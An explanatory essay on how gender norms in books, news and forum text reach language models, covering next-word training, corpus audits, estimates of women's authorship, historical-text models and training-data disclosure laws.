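# How books, news and online forums pass gender norms into language models

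## How does a gender norm get from training text into a language model?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people. That writing carries assumptions about women, men, and sexual and gender minorities (people who are not heterosexual, or whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth or falls outside man and woman).

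A gender norm is a shared expectation about what people of a gender are, do or should do, or about which genders exist. Some norms appear in text as outright statements, such as "boys don't cry". Others appear in habits of wording that no author meant as a claim about gender. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) names books, online news and online forums as the places where models learn these norms, and few researchers would dispute it. But the extent to which researchers have demonstrated this route, rather than assumed it, varies considerably from claim to claim.

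### Predicting the next word

A language model first learns to predict the next word from a large body of text called a pretraining corpus. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one such as "nonbinary" may be split into "non", "bi" and "nary". At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a word in several pieces is the product of the pieces' probabilities, so pieces at 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 give the whole word 0.0045. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Some older models, such as Facebook's RoBERTa, instead predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it,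 but training adjusts their parameters in the same way.

A toy example shows how a norm can get in this way. Suppose the phrase "the nurse said that" occurs 100 times in a corpus, with "she" as the next word in 90 cases and "he" in the other 10. The training procedure scores each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came. If the model gives "she" the probability *p* and "he" the rest, its average loss over the hundred sentences is

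L(*p*) = −0.9 ln *p* − 0.1 ln(1 − *p*)

Suppose a text has a hundred sentences about nurses, ninety with "she" and ten with "he", and a model gives "she" a probability of *p* and "he" a probability of 1 − *p*. The model's average loss on these pronouns is 0.693 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.325 at *p* = 0.9. At *p* = 0.99 it rises to 0.470, because the model gives "he" a probability of only 0.01 and so has a large loss on each of the ten "he" sentences. The loss is lowest where 0.9/*p* equals 0.1/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.9. So a model that fits this text gives "she" a probability near 0.9, although none of the sentences states that nurses are women or ought to be.

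The 0.9 could be called a statistic rather than a norm, and if nine nurses in ten really are women, it seems a fair estimate for a nurse about whom nothing else is known. But the model is trained on what people wrote about the workforce, which can differ from the workforce itself. The figure also starts to work like a norm when the model has to write about a particular nurse. Finnish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a model translating a Finnish sentence about a nurse into English often has to use one or the other, and it picks the one that is more common for nurses in the corpus.

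A real model uses the same parameters for every context, instead of the toy example's table of phrases and counts. The hundred sentences therefore also affect what it predicts after "the nurse picked up", and thousands of other sentences about hospitals, uniforms and doctors affect what it predicts after "the nurse said that". This is a large part of why the route is hard to trace, since removing any single passage usually wouldn't make the expectation go away.

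Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, preferences or graded tasks. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data (from tasks in which the model earns a score) and records of which answers people preferred for its Gemini 3 Pro family. The people who write and rate those answers also have expectations about gender. When an assistant calls a nurse "she", a reader cannot tell from the answer alone which stage of training the pronoun came from.

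### Representation, association and the genders a text names

Researchers often use the word "bias" for several properties of a text. It helps to distinguish three of them, because a corpus can be balanced in one and lopsided in another.

Representation is how often a group appears in a corpus. If a corpus has 1,000 sentences about men and 200 about women, men have five times as many sentences as women, regardless of how the sentences describe them.

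Association is how strongly a group is linked with a trait, job or topic, regardless of how often the group appears. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about men, 50 of which mention cooking, and 200 about women, 40 of which do. Cooking appears in 5% of the men's sentences and 20% of the women's, so its association with women is four times as strong. But 50 of the 90 cooking sentences are about men, because the corpus has more sentences about men overall. A model that fits this text would lean slightly towards "he" after a mention of cooking, but would be four times as likely to bring up cooking after mentioning a woman as after mentioning a man. Two auditors could therefore measure correctly and still report opposite stereotypes, if one tested which pronoun follows cooking and the other tested how often cooking follows each gender.

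The remaining property is which genders a text names. A parenting guide that calls every newborn "a boy or a girl" conveys the norm that there are two genders and that a baby's body determines which one applies. It does so even if it gives boys and girls equal space and the same toys, and so has even representation and no skewed association. Balancing the counts of "she" and "he" would not change that norm, and a model trained only on such guides would have almost no basis for interpreting the word "nonbinary".

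### The corpora that outsiders can inspect

The make-up of a handful of corpora is public. Five of them come up often in research on gender, or are likely to.

| Corpus | Size | Books | News | Forums and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's training text (2019) | 160 GB | Self-published novels | A dedicated set of English news articles | No forum posts as such, but web pages that Reddit users had voted up |
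| C4 (from a 2019 web crawl) | 156 billion tokens | Pages from the publishing platform Scribd | New York Times, Los Angeles Times, Al Jazeera and others | Whatever the crawl caught |
| The Pile (2020) | 825 GiB | Books3 (mostly in copyright), Project Gutenberg, self-published books | Within its web pages | Stack Exchange, Hacker News, Ubuntu chat logs |
| Dolma (2023) | 3 trillion tokens | Project Gutenberg | Mostly within its web pages | Reddit |
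| Common Pile (2025) | 8 TB | Books out of copyright, many from before 1929 | Sites with open licences | Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions, Ubuntu chat logs |

All five also contain encyclopedia text, chiefly from Wikipedia, and the three newest add scientific papers and computer code in bulk.

C4 is the training dataset that outsiders have described most closely. Google researchers made it from a single month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used it to train a model called T5. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 365 million documents in C4. Google's patent archive, which includes machine translations of foreign patents, supplied more text than any other website. Wikipedia and several newspapers were also among the top 25 sites. Dodge and colleagues used the dates on which the Internet Archive first saved a sample of the pages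 to estimate that 92% of the text came from 2011 to 2019, so C4 mostly reflects how people wrote in the 2010s.

For legal reasons, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) accepted only text in the public domain or under an open licence. The Pile had included copyrighted books without permission, and copyright takedown notices followed. In the United States, the Common Pile's rule lets in books published before 1929 and keeps out nearly all later fiction. The collection also includes British parliamentary debates back to 1918, centuries of American court decisions, and forums where mostly programmers help one another. Unfortunately for research on gender norms, the text that scholars can most safely share and study is older, more official and more technical than what most people read.

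### What developers disclose about current models

None of these corpora is the training text of a leading model in 2026. Two laws now require developers to describe their training text, but neither has led to figures for how much of it is fiction, news or forum posts.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The template requires little information relevant to gender. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*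 (2025), providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three size ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". They describe demographic features of the data only where that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

The summaries give correspondingly little detail. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticks the highest size range, which makes the corpus at least 60 times the size of C4. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl. It describes the text as general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code and "other text", and does not mention novels or newspapers. Its description of the training text for GPT-5.2, a model some nine months older, is identical apart from the model's name. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content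 Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists "acquired physical texts" as one source. These are presumably books, but Anthropic does not disclose which ones or how many. Google mentions educational, government, legal and research websites.

OpenAI also discloses that it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text generated by its earlier models, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6. If an earlier model learned a habit of wording from a novel or a forum and repeated it in the text it generated, a newer model trained on that text could learn the habit too, even if its developers never included the original in the training data.

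The template asks for a list of the top 10% of crawled internet domains by amount of text, which would help a good deal. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here!* that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. The Commission's wording may be part of the reason. The form requests a list, but the notice before it describes a summary "in a summarised narrative form", and the companies have supplied narrative. By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the lab could find none. The lab graded GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The French company Pleias got A+ on both for two of its models, so a developer can be open while using the template. On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent providers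 its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's law, AB 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The first filings, from OpenAI and Anthropic, gave only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law on constitutional grounds. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, and on 18 November xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal. The court had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the law remains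 in force for now.

### What an audit or an experiment can show

An audit of a corpus counts features of the text, such as how many sentences mention women or how often "nurse" and "she" appear in the same sentence. It can show that the text contains a pattern a model could learn, but not that any model learned it. The pattern may be too weak to affect predictions, or other text may outweigh it.

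An audit tests a model's behaviour. The auditor gives the model the opening of a sentence and records the probabilities of different continuations, or has it write a few thousand stories and counts who does what in them. This works even when the training text is secret, as long as outsiders can use the model. However, an audit cannot identify the cause of the behaviour, because pretraining text, post-training and machine-generated text could each have produced the same result.

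It is better to compare a model's answers directly with its training text, as Dodge and colleagues did for ethnicity. They gave 294,000 two-choice questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5. One question, for instance, asked which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab", two of the most polarised of the 15 ethnicities tested. The researchers then examined paragraphs mentioning each group in C4, the web text used to train T5. Of the emotionally loaded words in those paragraphs, 73.2% were positive around "Jewish" and 65.7% around "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles and vanished in those from Al Jazeera, which suggests that the choice of news sources matters. The researchers note that earlier work had mostly assumed such biases came from pretraining data, because this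 was hard to check.

The match is suggestive, but it is a correlation for a single pair of groups. UnifiedQA was trained further on question-and-answer datasets after T5's pretraining, and these could have contributed.

Settling this question requires an intervention, an experiment that changes the training text, retrains the model and measures how its behaviour changes. In the nurse example, a researcher would change "she" to "he" in 40 of the 90 sentences, train a second model from scratch with everything else held constant, and compare the two. If the probability of "she" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, those sentences caused the model's preference for "she". If it falls only to 0.7, other text about nurses caused part of that preference. Ideally, the researcher trains several models on each version, because training on identical text produces slightly different models each time.

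The obstacle to retraining experiments is money. Dodge and colleagues estimated that just recreating C4 with Google's published scripts would cost thousands of dollars, before any training. Researchers can save money by training a finished model a little further on altered text, but the effects of the original corpus remain. They can also use small models, but a model trained on a hundred times as much text might not respond in the same way. Outsiders can audit GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 only as finished models, because only the companies that hold the training text can audit it or run the retraining experiment.

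## Who writes the training text, and whom is it about?

A claim that training text is "mostly male" could mean that men wrote most of it or that it is mostly about men, and the evidence for each is quite different. An author's gender doesn't determine the gender of the people in a book. Tolstoy wrote *Anna Karenina*, for example, and Hilary Mantel wrote three novels about Thomas Cromwell. A corpus could therefore be mostly by men and mostly about women.

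### The estimate that women wrote 26.5% of GPT-3's text

Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, estimated that women wrote 26.5% of the training text of GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT. OpenAI had disclosed the model's main sources and how much of the training came from each, but not who wrote them. For each source, Kuntz and Silva looked for a published percentage of women to use as a proxy for the share of the text women wrote, then took a weighted average.

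| Part of GPT-3's text | Weight | Share assigned to women | Whom the share describes | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | 19% | Patent owners, Wikipedia editors and reporters, averaged | 11.4 |
| WebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 22% | 31% | Reddit users in 2016 | 6.8 |
| Two book collections | 16% | 50% | Authors of recent books | 8.0 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Wikipedia editors worldwide as of 2011 | 0.3 |

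The weights add up to 101% because of rounding. None of the four shares describes the people who wrote GPT-3's training text. The Reddit figure fits worst because Reddit users chose the links in WebText2 but mostly did not write the linked pages. A woman's article is therefore counted as probably written by a man if a man linked to it.

The Common Crawl figure matters most because it makes up 60% of the estimate's weighting. Kuntz and Silva based it on C4, a different selection of Common Crawl pages from the one OpenAI used. They picked three kinds of site from C4's 25 largest and averaged the shares of women among US patent owners (13%), Wikipedia editors (9%) and reporters (36%). They weighted the three equally, although C4 has about five times as much text from patents as from Wikipedia. All 25 sites together supply only about 1% of C4, so the figure depends on the assumption that the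 other 99% has a similar share of women among its authors, and that OpenAI's selection does too.

If women wrote *c*% of Common Crawl and the other rows stay the same, the total is about (15 + 0.6*c*)%. It would be 45% if women wrote half of Common Crawl and about 20% if they wrote 9%. It would reach 50% if they wrote 58%.

Changing the smaller assumptions affects the total less. Kuntz and Silva mention two surveys in which women made up 27% and 46% of US reporters, and these give totals of 25% and 29%. Patent attorneys often draft patent applications, and 22% of those registered in the US in 2020 were women. Using that percentage gives a total of 28%. If GPT-3's books were like those of 1960, when women wrote 18% of published titles, the total would fall to 21%.

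The Wikipedia figure is also out of date. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, puts women at roughly 10–15% of editors. Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, examined 800 article–editor pairs, and the editor publicly identified as female in 14.2% of them. That count misses women who do not state their gender. Using 14.2% for Wikipedia throughout the calculation raises the total to 28%.

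Combining the lowest of these alternatives gives about 20%, and combining the highest gives about 32%. Women probably wrote well under half of GPT-3's text, but "26.5%" is far more precise than the evidence allows. Kuntz and Silva more or less agree. They present the number of guesses they had to make as their main finding and as an argument for disclosure. Their sources also sort authors only into men and women, so nonbinary authors do not appear.

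Outsiders don't know how heavily each source is weighted in the training text of a leading 2026 model. Part of GPT-6 Astra's training text is also machine-generated, so that part has no human authors to count.

### Whom Wikipedia covers

On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of the biographies in the English Wikipedia (435,186 of 2,135,812) were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write missing articles about women. The share was 15.53% in October 2014. About 28% of the biographies added in 2025 were about women, which raised the overall share by only a quarter of a percentage point.

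Sport explains much of the gender gap in Wikipedia biographies of younger people. Women are the subjects of 24.5% of the biographies of living people born in the 1990s. When the Wikipedia editor Andrew Gray left out athletes in a 2023 analysis, their share rose to 50.5%. For people born in the 1940s, leaving out athletes raises women's share only from 19.3% to 22.7%. The overall figure of 20% therefore combines an older generation in which most famous people were men with a huge number of articles about male footballers and other sportsmen.

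The gender gap in Wikipedia biographies has reversed in at least one profession. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reports a study by David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of leading US research universities. Until 2018 the women were less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely. The women's biographies tended to be longer, although women with biographies had published less on average than men with biographies. Members of Women in Red, a project open to editors of any gender, wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015. Women are still a small minority of Wikipedia's editors, so an encyclopedia's coverage of women can change much faster than the makeup of its editors.

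### How favourably Common Crawl portrays people

Even if there were as many biographies of women as of men, they could still portray the two very differently. Regard is a score for how favourably a text portrays a person or group, rather than for its general tone. For example, "She survived a brutal attack" is grim in tone but does not portray the woman unfavourably.

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to score regard across a large web corpus. The software first searches for 97 keywords that name groups of people, such as "female", "Muslim" or "deaf". Many matches don't refer to people, as in a sentence about female fireflies, so a small classifier filters these out. A second classifier labels whether the text shows positive, neutral or negative regard for the person. To train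 the classifiers cheaply, the researchers had larger Mixtral models label example sentences.

They then look for words that are both unusually common around a group and unusually likely to come with a given kind of regard. For a word *w*, a group *a* and a type of regard *r*, the score is the smaller of two ratios:

min( *p*(*w*|*a*) / average over groups, *p*(*r*|*w*, *a*) / average over types of regard )

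Suppose "hysterical" appeared in 0.2% of sentences about women and in 0.1% of sentences about the average group. The first ratio would be 2. If 70% of the sentences with "hysterical" portrayed the women negatively, the second ratio would be 0.7 divided by one third, or 2.1, and the score would be 2. If only 20% did, the second ratio and the score would both drop to 0.6. A word that is rarely used negatively therefore ranks low, however common it is.

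The first classifier agreed with Mixtral about as well as human annotators agreed with one another. The regard classifier scored 0.91 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy (micro-averaged F1), but two Mixtral models had checked the test answers, so the score mainly shows that a small model can copy Mixtral's judgements, including any prejudices in them.

Udagawa and colleagues applied the method to sentences from more than 3 million English documents in Common Crawl. They published results for race and nationality, but none for gender or sexual orientation. White people had the largest share of negative regard of any racial group, at over 20% of sentences, and words such as "supremacist" and "racists" stood out. This probably reflects when writers choose to mention that someone is white more than how they regard white people in general.

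The same problem would affect any figures for gender. The keywords for gender and sexuality are "female", "male", "nonbinary", "queer" and "trans". The method would skip most sentences about women, because they use words such as "she", "my sister" or "Dr Patel" instead. It would include police descriptions of "a white male", which are not typical of how people write about men. The list also lacks "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", so the method could not measure regard for those groups even if the researchers published every score.

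### Abstract words and masculine words

Counting people in biographies, beside occupations in Dolma, or in Spanish and Valencian corpora cannot detect a gender norm that concerns no job or person. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) found one such pattern: language models tend to associate a word or phrase more strongly with men the more abstract it is.

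Guilbeault and Desikan measured gender association with embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. For each of five pairs (man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl), they subtracted the feminine embedding from the masculine one, then averaged the differences to get a direction that runs from feminine to masculine. A term's gender score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and this direction, so a positive score means that the term is closer to the masculine end. For abstractness, they used people's ratings of about 40,000 words and 63,000 phrases, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

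The correlation between masculinity and concreteness was negative in all 12 models tested, which included word2vec, BERT and a recent OpenAI embedding model. The average correlation was *r* = −0.174, so gender scores account for only about 3% of the variation in concreteness. The link is weaker for single words (*r* = −0.085, under 1%) and stronger for phrases (*r* = −0.252, about 6%). The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, against 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. The association is slight across the whole vocabulary, and a word's gender score would be a poor guide to its concreteness.

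Abstract words lean masculine across most topics, though. Guilbeault and Desikan removed words for people, such as "waitress", and sorted the rest by topic. In 33 of 35 topics, the most abstract third of words was more masculine than the most concrete third. Among words for communication, "crying" and "whisper" were feminine and concrete, while "justify" and "vindicate" were masculine and abstract. The pattern also appeared in free association, where people and models give their first word associations for a prompt. More abstract prompts drew more masculine answers from people (an average *r* of −0.18) and from Llama 3 (−0.22), Claude 3.5 Haiku (−0.18) and Mistral (−0.14).

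A corpus could have equal numbers of women and men in every occupation and still link reasoning with men and physical things with women. The reason for this link is less clear. English writers long used "man" and "he" for people in general, often in abstract sentences about rights or human nature, and that habit alone could associate abstract words with masculine ones. This would still be a gender norm, because it treats men as the default human beings, but it is not quite the norm that men are better at abstract thought. The study audited only finished models, so it cannot trace the link to particular sources.

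### Does male authorship make a model's output biased?

Kuntz and Silva ask whether it is "any surprise" that models disfavour female job applicants if the training text's authors are mostly men. They cite research showing that women use more pronouns than men, and that male bloggers write more about politics, technology and money while female bloggers write more about their personal lives. These are differences in style and topic, but the inference from male authorship to biased models depends on men and women writing differently about what women are like or ought to do.

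Text with more women authors may not carry fewer gender norms. Kuntz and Silva report that women are over-represented among self-published authors, but they also relay a concern that self-publishing favours erotica and fan fiction that reinforce gender roles. The books in GPT-3's training text could therefore have more women authors than its other sources and still be a rich source of gender norms. Patents have few women authors, but they rarely discuss women or men at all.

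A model's biased outputs do not clearly show that the bias comes from who wrote its training text. In a 2023 experiment, a model translated 56 descriptions of software work from Finnish and chose "she" most of the time for only four of them. Text in which most programmers are men could produce that result no matter who wrote it.

Suppose that men use "she" for nurses 95% of the time and women 75%, and that both write about nurses equally often. If women write 26.5% of the text, "she" makes up 89.7% of the pronouns for nurses. If women write half, it makes up 85%. So even with a 20-point difference between male and female authors, raising women's share of the text to half changes the share of "she" in the text the model learns from by less than five points. If the difference between authors were five points, the change would be about one point.

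Authorship could have a larger effect by changing which topics the text covers. If women wrote more of the training text, more of it might be about subjects that women write about more often than men do, and a model would probably handle those subjects better. Kuntz and Silva similarly predict that models will reproduce women's perspectives less often or less precisely. Their prediction seems more plausible to me than the claim about job applicants.

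In the abstraction study, authorship might directly shape the association between abstract and masculine words. Guilbeault and Desikan cite earlier research on blog posts, speeches in the US Congress and other material, which found that men tend to use more abstract language than women. If men also write more about men, abstract and masculine words would end up in the same texts. But embeddings don't record who wrote each text, so Guilbeault and Desikan cannot separate this explanation from the others.

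As a first test, which needs no language model, researchers could compare how male and female authors describe women and men in articles from the same newspaper, section and year. If the two groups' descriptions matched, a change in the share of women authors could alter a model's norms only by changing the mix of topics.

If they differed, the next step would be to train several models from scratch on text by men and several on text by women, with the same amount of text, the same genres and dates, and closely matched topics. Researchers would then compare the models' pronouns, stories and judgements of job applicants. Repeating the experiment with each group's natural mix of topics would show how much of any difference came from subject matter. The difference could explain the behaviour of an assistant such as ChatGPT only if it survived post-training.

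Kuntz and Silva did not run such an experiment. A web crawl would be a poor place to start because many pages have no named author. Books and newspapers usually have one, although pen names and ghostwriters would still cause some errors.

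## What gender norms do books carry?

Developers have mostly trained models on whatever books were free or easy to copy. The gender norms in a book collection therefore depend on how its compilers found the books, and especially on which genres and periods the collection covers.

### Romances, bestsellers and books out of copyright

Around 2014, researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT downloaded thousands of free novels from Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books, and kept those longer than 20,000 words. The result, BookCorpus, became part of the training text of Google's BERT, Facebook's RoBERTa and OpenAI's first GPT model, although hardly anyone had described its contents.

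In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined the files and found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038 that researchers usually cited. Romance made up 26.1% of the files, ahead of fantasy (13.6%) and science fiction (7.5%). Vampire novels had their own folder of 600 files, over three times as many as historical fiction. Romance was only 16.0% of the books that Smashwords listed in 2021. Duplicates may explain part of the difference, since a young adult romance could be in two folders. But a model trained on both copies learns from the book twice, so the count that includes duplicates is arguably more relevant.

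The share of romance matters because the genre is about what men and women want from each other. A corpus with a lot of romance probably has far more sentences about women than a corpus of patents does, but its gender associations may still be very conventional. Bandy and Vincent give one example, a novel called *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, which Smashwords tags with "alpha male" and "submissive female". They did not count how many of the romances are like it or measure gender norms in the rest of the collection. Their audit shows the mix of genres, and the norms have to be inferred from that.

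A small number of prolific authors may also have a large influence. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the top 10% of authors by word count had written 59% of the words. If a few of them favoured the same kind of hero, that hero would appear many times in a model's training data.

Books3, the collection of mostly copyrighted books in the Pile, is much larger (around 200,000 books) and closer to what people buy in shops. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) checked it for 593 novels, nearly all from American bestseller lists. They found 59% of the novels from the 1950s and 92% of those from the 2000s. Project Gutenberg, which offers about 70,000 mostly out-of-copyright books, had between 3% and 8% of the novels from each decade.

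Book collections that avoid copyright trouble carry much older gender norms. In the United States, books published before 1 January 1931 are now out of copyright, and that cutoff moves forward one year each year (Willison 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Dolma and the Common Pile both rely on such books, so many of their books come from a time when few women could vote.

### Old books carry old norms

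The best-known evidence on how the norms in text have changed predates today's language models. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used embeddings that other researchers had trained separately on each decade of the twentieth century. The text came from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. For each decade, Garg and colleagues averaged the embeddings of words for men into one point, *m*, and those of words for women into another, *f*. The gender score of any other word *w* is then a difference between two distances:

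‖*w* − *m*‖ − ‖*w* − *f*‖

If "nurse" is 1.1 from the men's point and 1.0 from the women's, its score is 0.1. A word's score is positive if it is closer to the women's point and negative if it is closer to the men's.

In every decade from 1910 to 1990, occupations with a larger share of women in the US census had higher scores. A given score also corresponded to about the same share of women in each decade (about 12% for a score of −0.05, for example), so scores can reasonably be compared across decades. On average, occupation scores leaned towards men, but the lean shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered these jobs.

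The adjectives most closely associated with women also changed. The top three were "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial" in 1990. "Hysterical" was in the top five in 1920 but had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990. Garg and colleagues warn that the ranking of any single word is noisy, and "morbid" seems to be an example, so trends for whole groups of words are better evidence. Words for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", became more closely associated with women over the century, especially after the 1960s. The association between women and words for physical appearance did not change significantly.

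Garg and colleagues compared all the adjective scores between pairs of decades. They found that the decades up to the 1960s resembled one another, as did those from the 1970s on, with a sharp break between the two groups. The break coincides with the American women's movement, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the movement caused it. All American books now old enough to be out of copyright were published well before the break.

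The scores also show that a text can carry a stereotype of a job as well as a record of who does it. In embeddings trained on Google News, Garg and colleagues tried to predict each occupation's score from both the share of women in the job and how feminine people on a crowdsourcing site judged the job to be. The judgements predicted the score, and including the real share of women did not significantly improve the prediction.

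Madhusudan and colleagues compared decades by training separate copies of three existing models (Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro) on bestselling novels from each decade between the 1950s and the 2010s. Each copy completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times per sentence, and GPT-4 sorted the answers by gender. Women held the leadership roles in 8% of answers from copies trained on 1950s novels and 22% from copies trained on 2010s novels. References to same-sex relationships rose from 0% with 1980s novels to 10% with 2000s novels.

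The rise was uneven. For leadership roles, the share of women jumped from 4% to 12% in the 1990s, so it must have been lower shortly before then than in the 1950s. The counts are also small. For one sentence and one model, a rise from 4% to 12% means six answers in 50 instead of two. Still, the long-run direction agrees with Garg and colleagues' results, which came from different books and a different method. Even the newest novels led the models to put a man in charge most of the time, which suggests that recent bestsellers don't guarantee balance.

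### Models trained only on old text

Since 2026, researchers have had a more direct way to see what old text teaches, because several groups have trained language models from scratch on old text alone. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released the best known of these models, Talkie, in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Books are only part of that text, which also includes newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026).

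The gender findings so far are mostly anecdotes. Boing Boing reprints Talkie's advice that a gentleman calling on a lady should send up his card, let her decide whether to come down, and visit no more than once a fortnight in winter. The man takes the initiative and the woman grants or refuses, much as in an etiquette manual of the period, which may be where the advice comes from. The model's page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, lists such manuals among the sources of the question-and-answer examples that turned the base model into a chatbot. So the advice could come from a small set of post-training examples, and it doesn't show what the model learned from the 260 billion tokens.

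Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes a slightly more systematic test, which asked Talkie for its profession, age and place of residence in 70 runs. The answers were overwhelmingly male, with a surprising number of Londoners, and the professions included "Physician", "Journalist", "Gentleman" and "Compositor". These are roughly the people who got into print in the nineteenth century. The result fits the idea that a model's default speaker resembles the people who wrote its training text, but "Gentleman" is also the answer a reader of the period's texts would expect to a question about someone's profession.

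Other historical models have produced even less evidence on gender. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of Classical Chinese, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, notes that print from the period contains a good deal of misogyny, but its worked example concerns antisemitism. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,344 historical events for their 7-billion-parameter model. The test measures factual knowledge of the world before 1913 and doesn't cover assumptions about women.

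A proper comparison would be fairly easy with Talkie. Its makers also released a base model with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on modern web text. Researchers could give both base models the same unfinished sentences about nurses, wives and doctors and compare the probabilities they assign to the next word. The difference would reflect the kind of text as well as its age, since patents and newspapers from 1925 differ from today's web pages in more than age.

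Such a model would also show only what people printed and libraries kept. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cautions against treating a historical model as a person from 1930, and *Chronologic* (2026) similarly cautions that the written record is a biased sample of the past. A maid in 1910 may have had quite different views on women from an etiquette writer's, but she was much less likely to publish them.

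### Stories from outside books

A corpus without books would still contain stories. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to rate about 13 million short passages from Dolma on features of stories, such as conflict, sensory detail and focalization. Focalization is how far a passage presents events from a particular character's point of view.

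Reddit posts and the old books of Project Gutenberg both scored high on focalization and conflict and lower on how firmly they place events in time, while Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern. A Reddit post about a quarrel with a boyfriend, like a chapter of a novel, has a narrator, feelings and an opponent. Personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections also scored high on focalization.

Johnson and colleagues' results make it harder to claim that a model learned its heroes and heroines from novels, because a norm about who acts and who waits to be rescued could equally come from people writing about their own lives. The differences within Reddit were slightly larger than those across the whole sample, so adding or removing a source by its label is a crude way to change which stories a model learns from. However, the study did not measure gender or test any model's behaviour, and it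 deliberately oversampled stories, so its figures don't show what share of Dolma is stories.

### The talking animals

Stories about talking animals are unusually good for comparing books, people and models, because a bear who needs to go to the river could be male or female.

Melanie Walsh of the University of Washington and three data journalists read around 300 picture books for The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025). They chose the most popular books on the reading site Goodreads, about 30 per decade since 1950 plus a group of older ones. They recorded the pronouns and titles used for each book's animals and ignored visual hints such as bow ties. Of more than 800 characters, 66.1% were male and 31.3% female. Birds, ducks and cats were more often female, while frogs, wolves and bears were more often male.

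The Pudding found that this broad pattern was stable over time, although pigs became more likely to be female around 2000, with books such as *Olivia*. Earlier research found that female human characters became steadily more common in children's books during the twentieth century, while female animals did not. Newer books in a genre may therefore change one gender norm but keep another.

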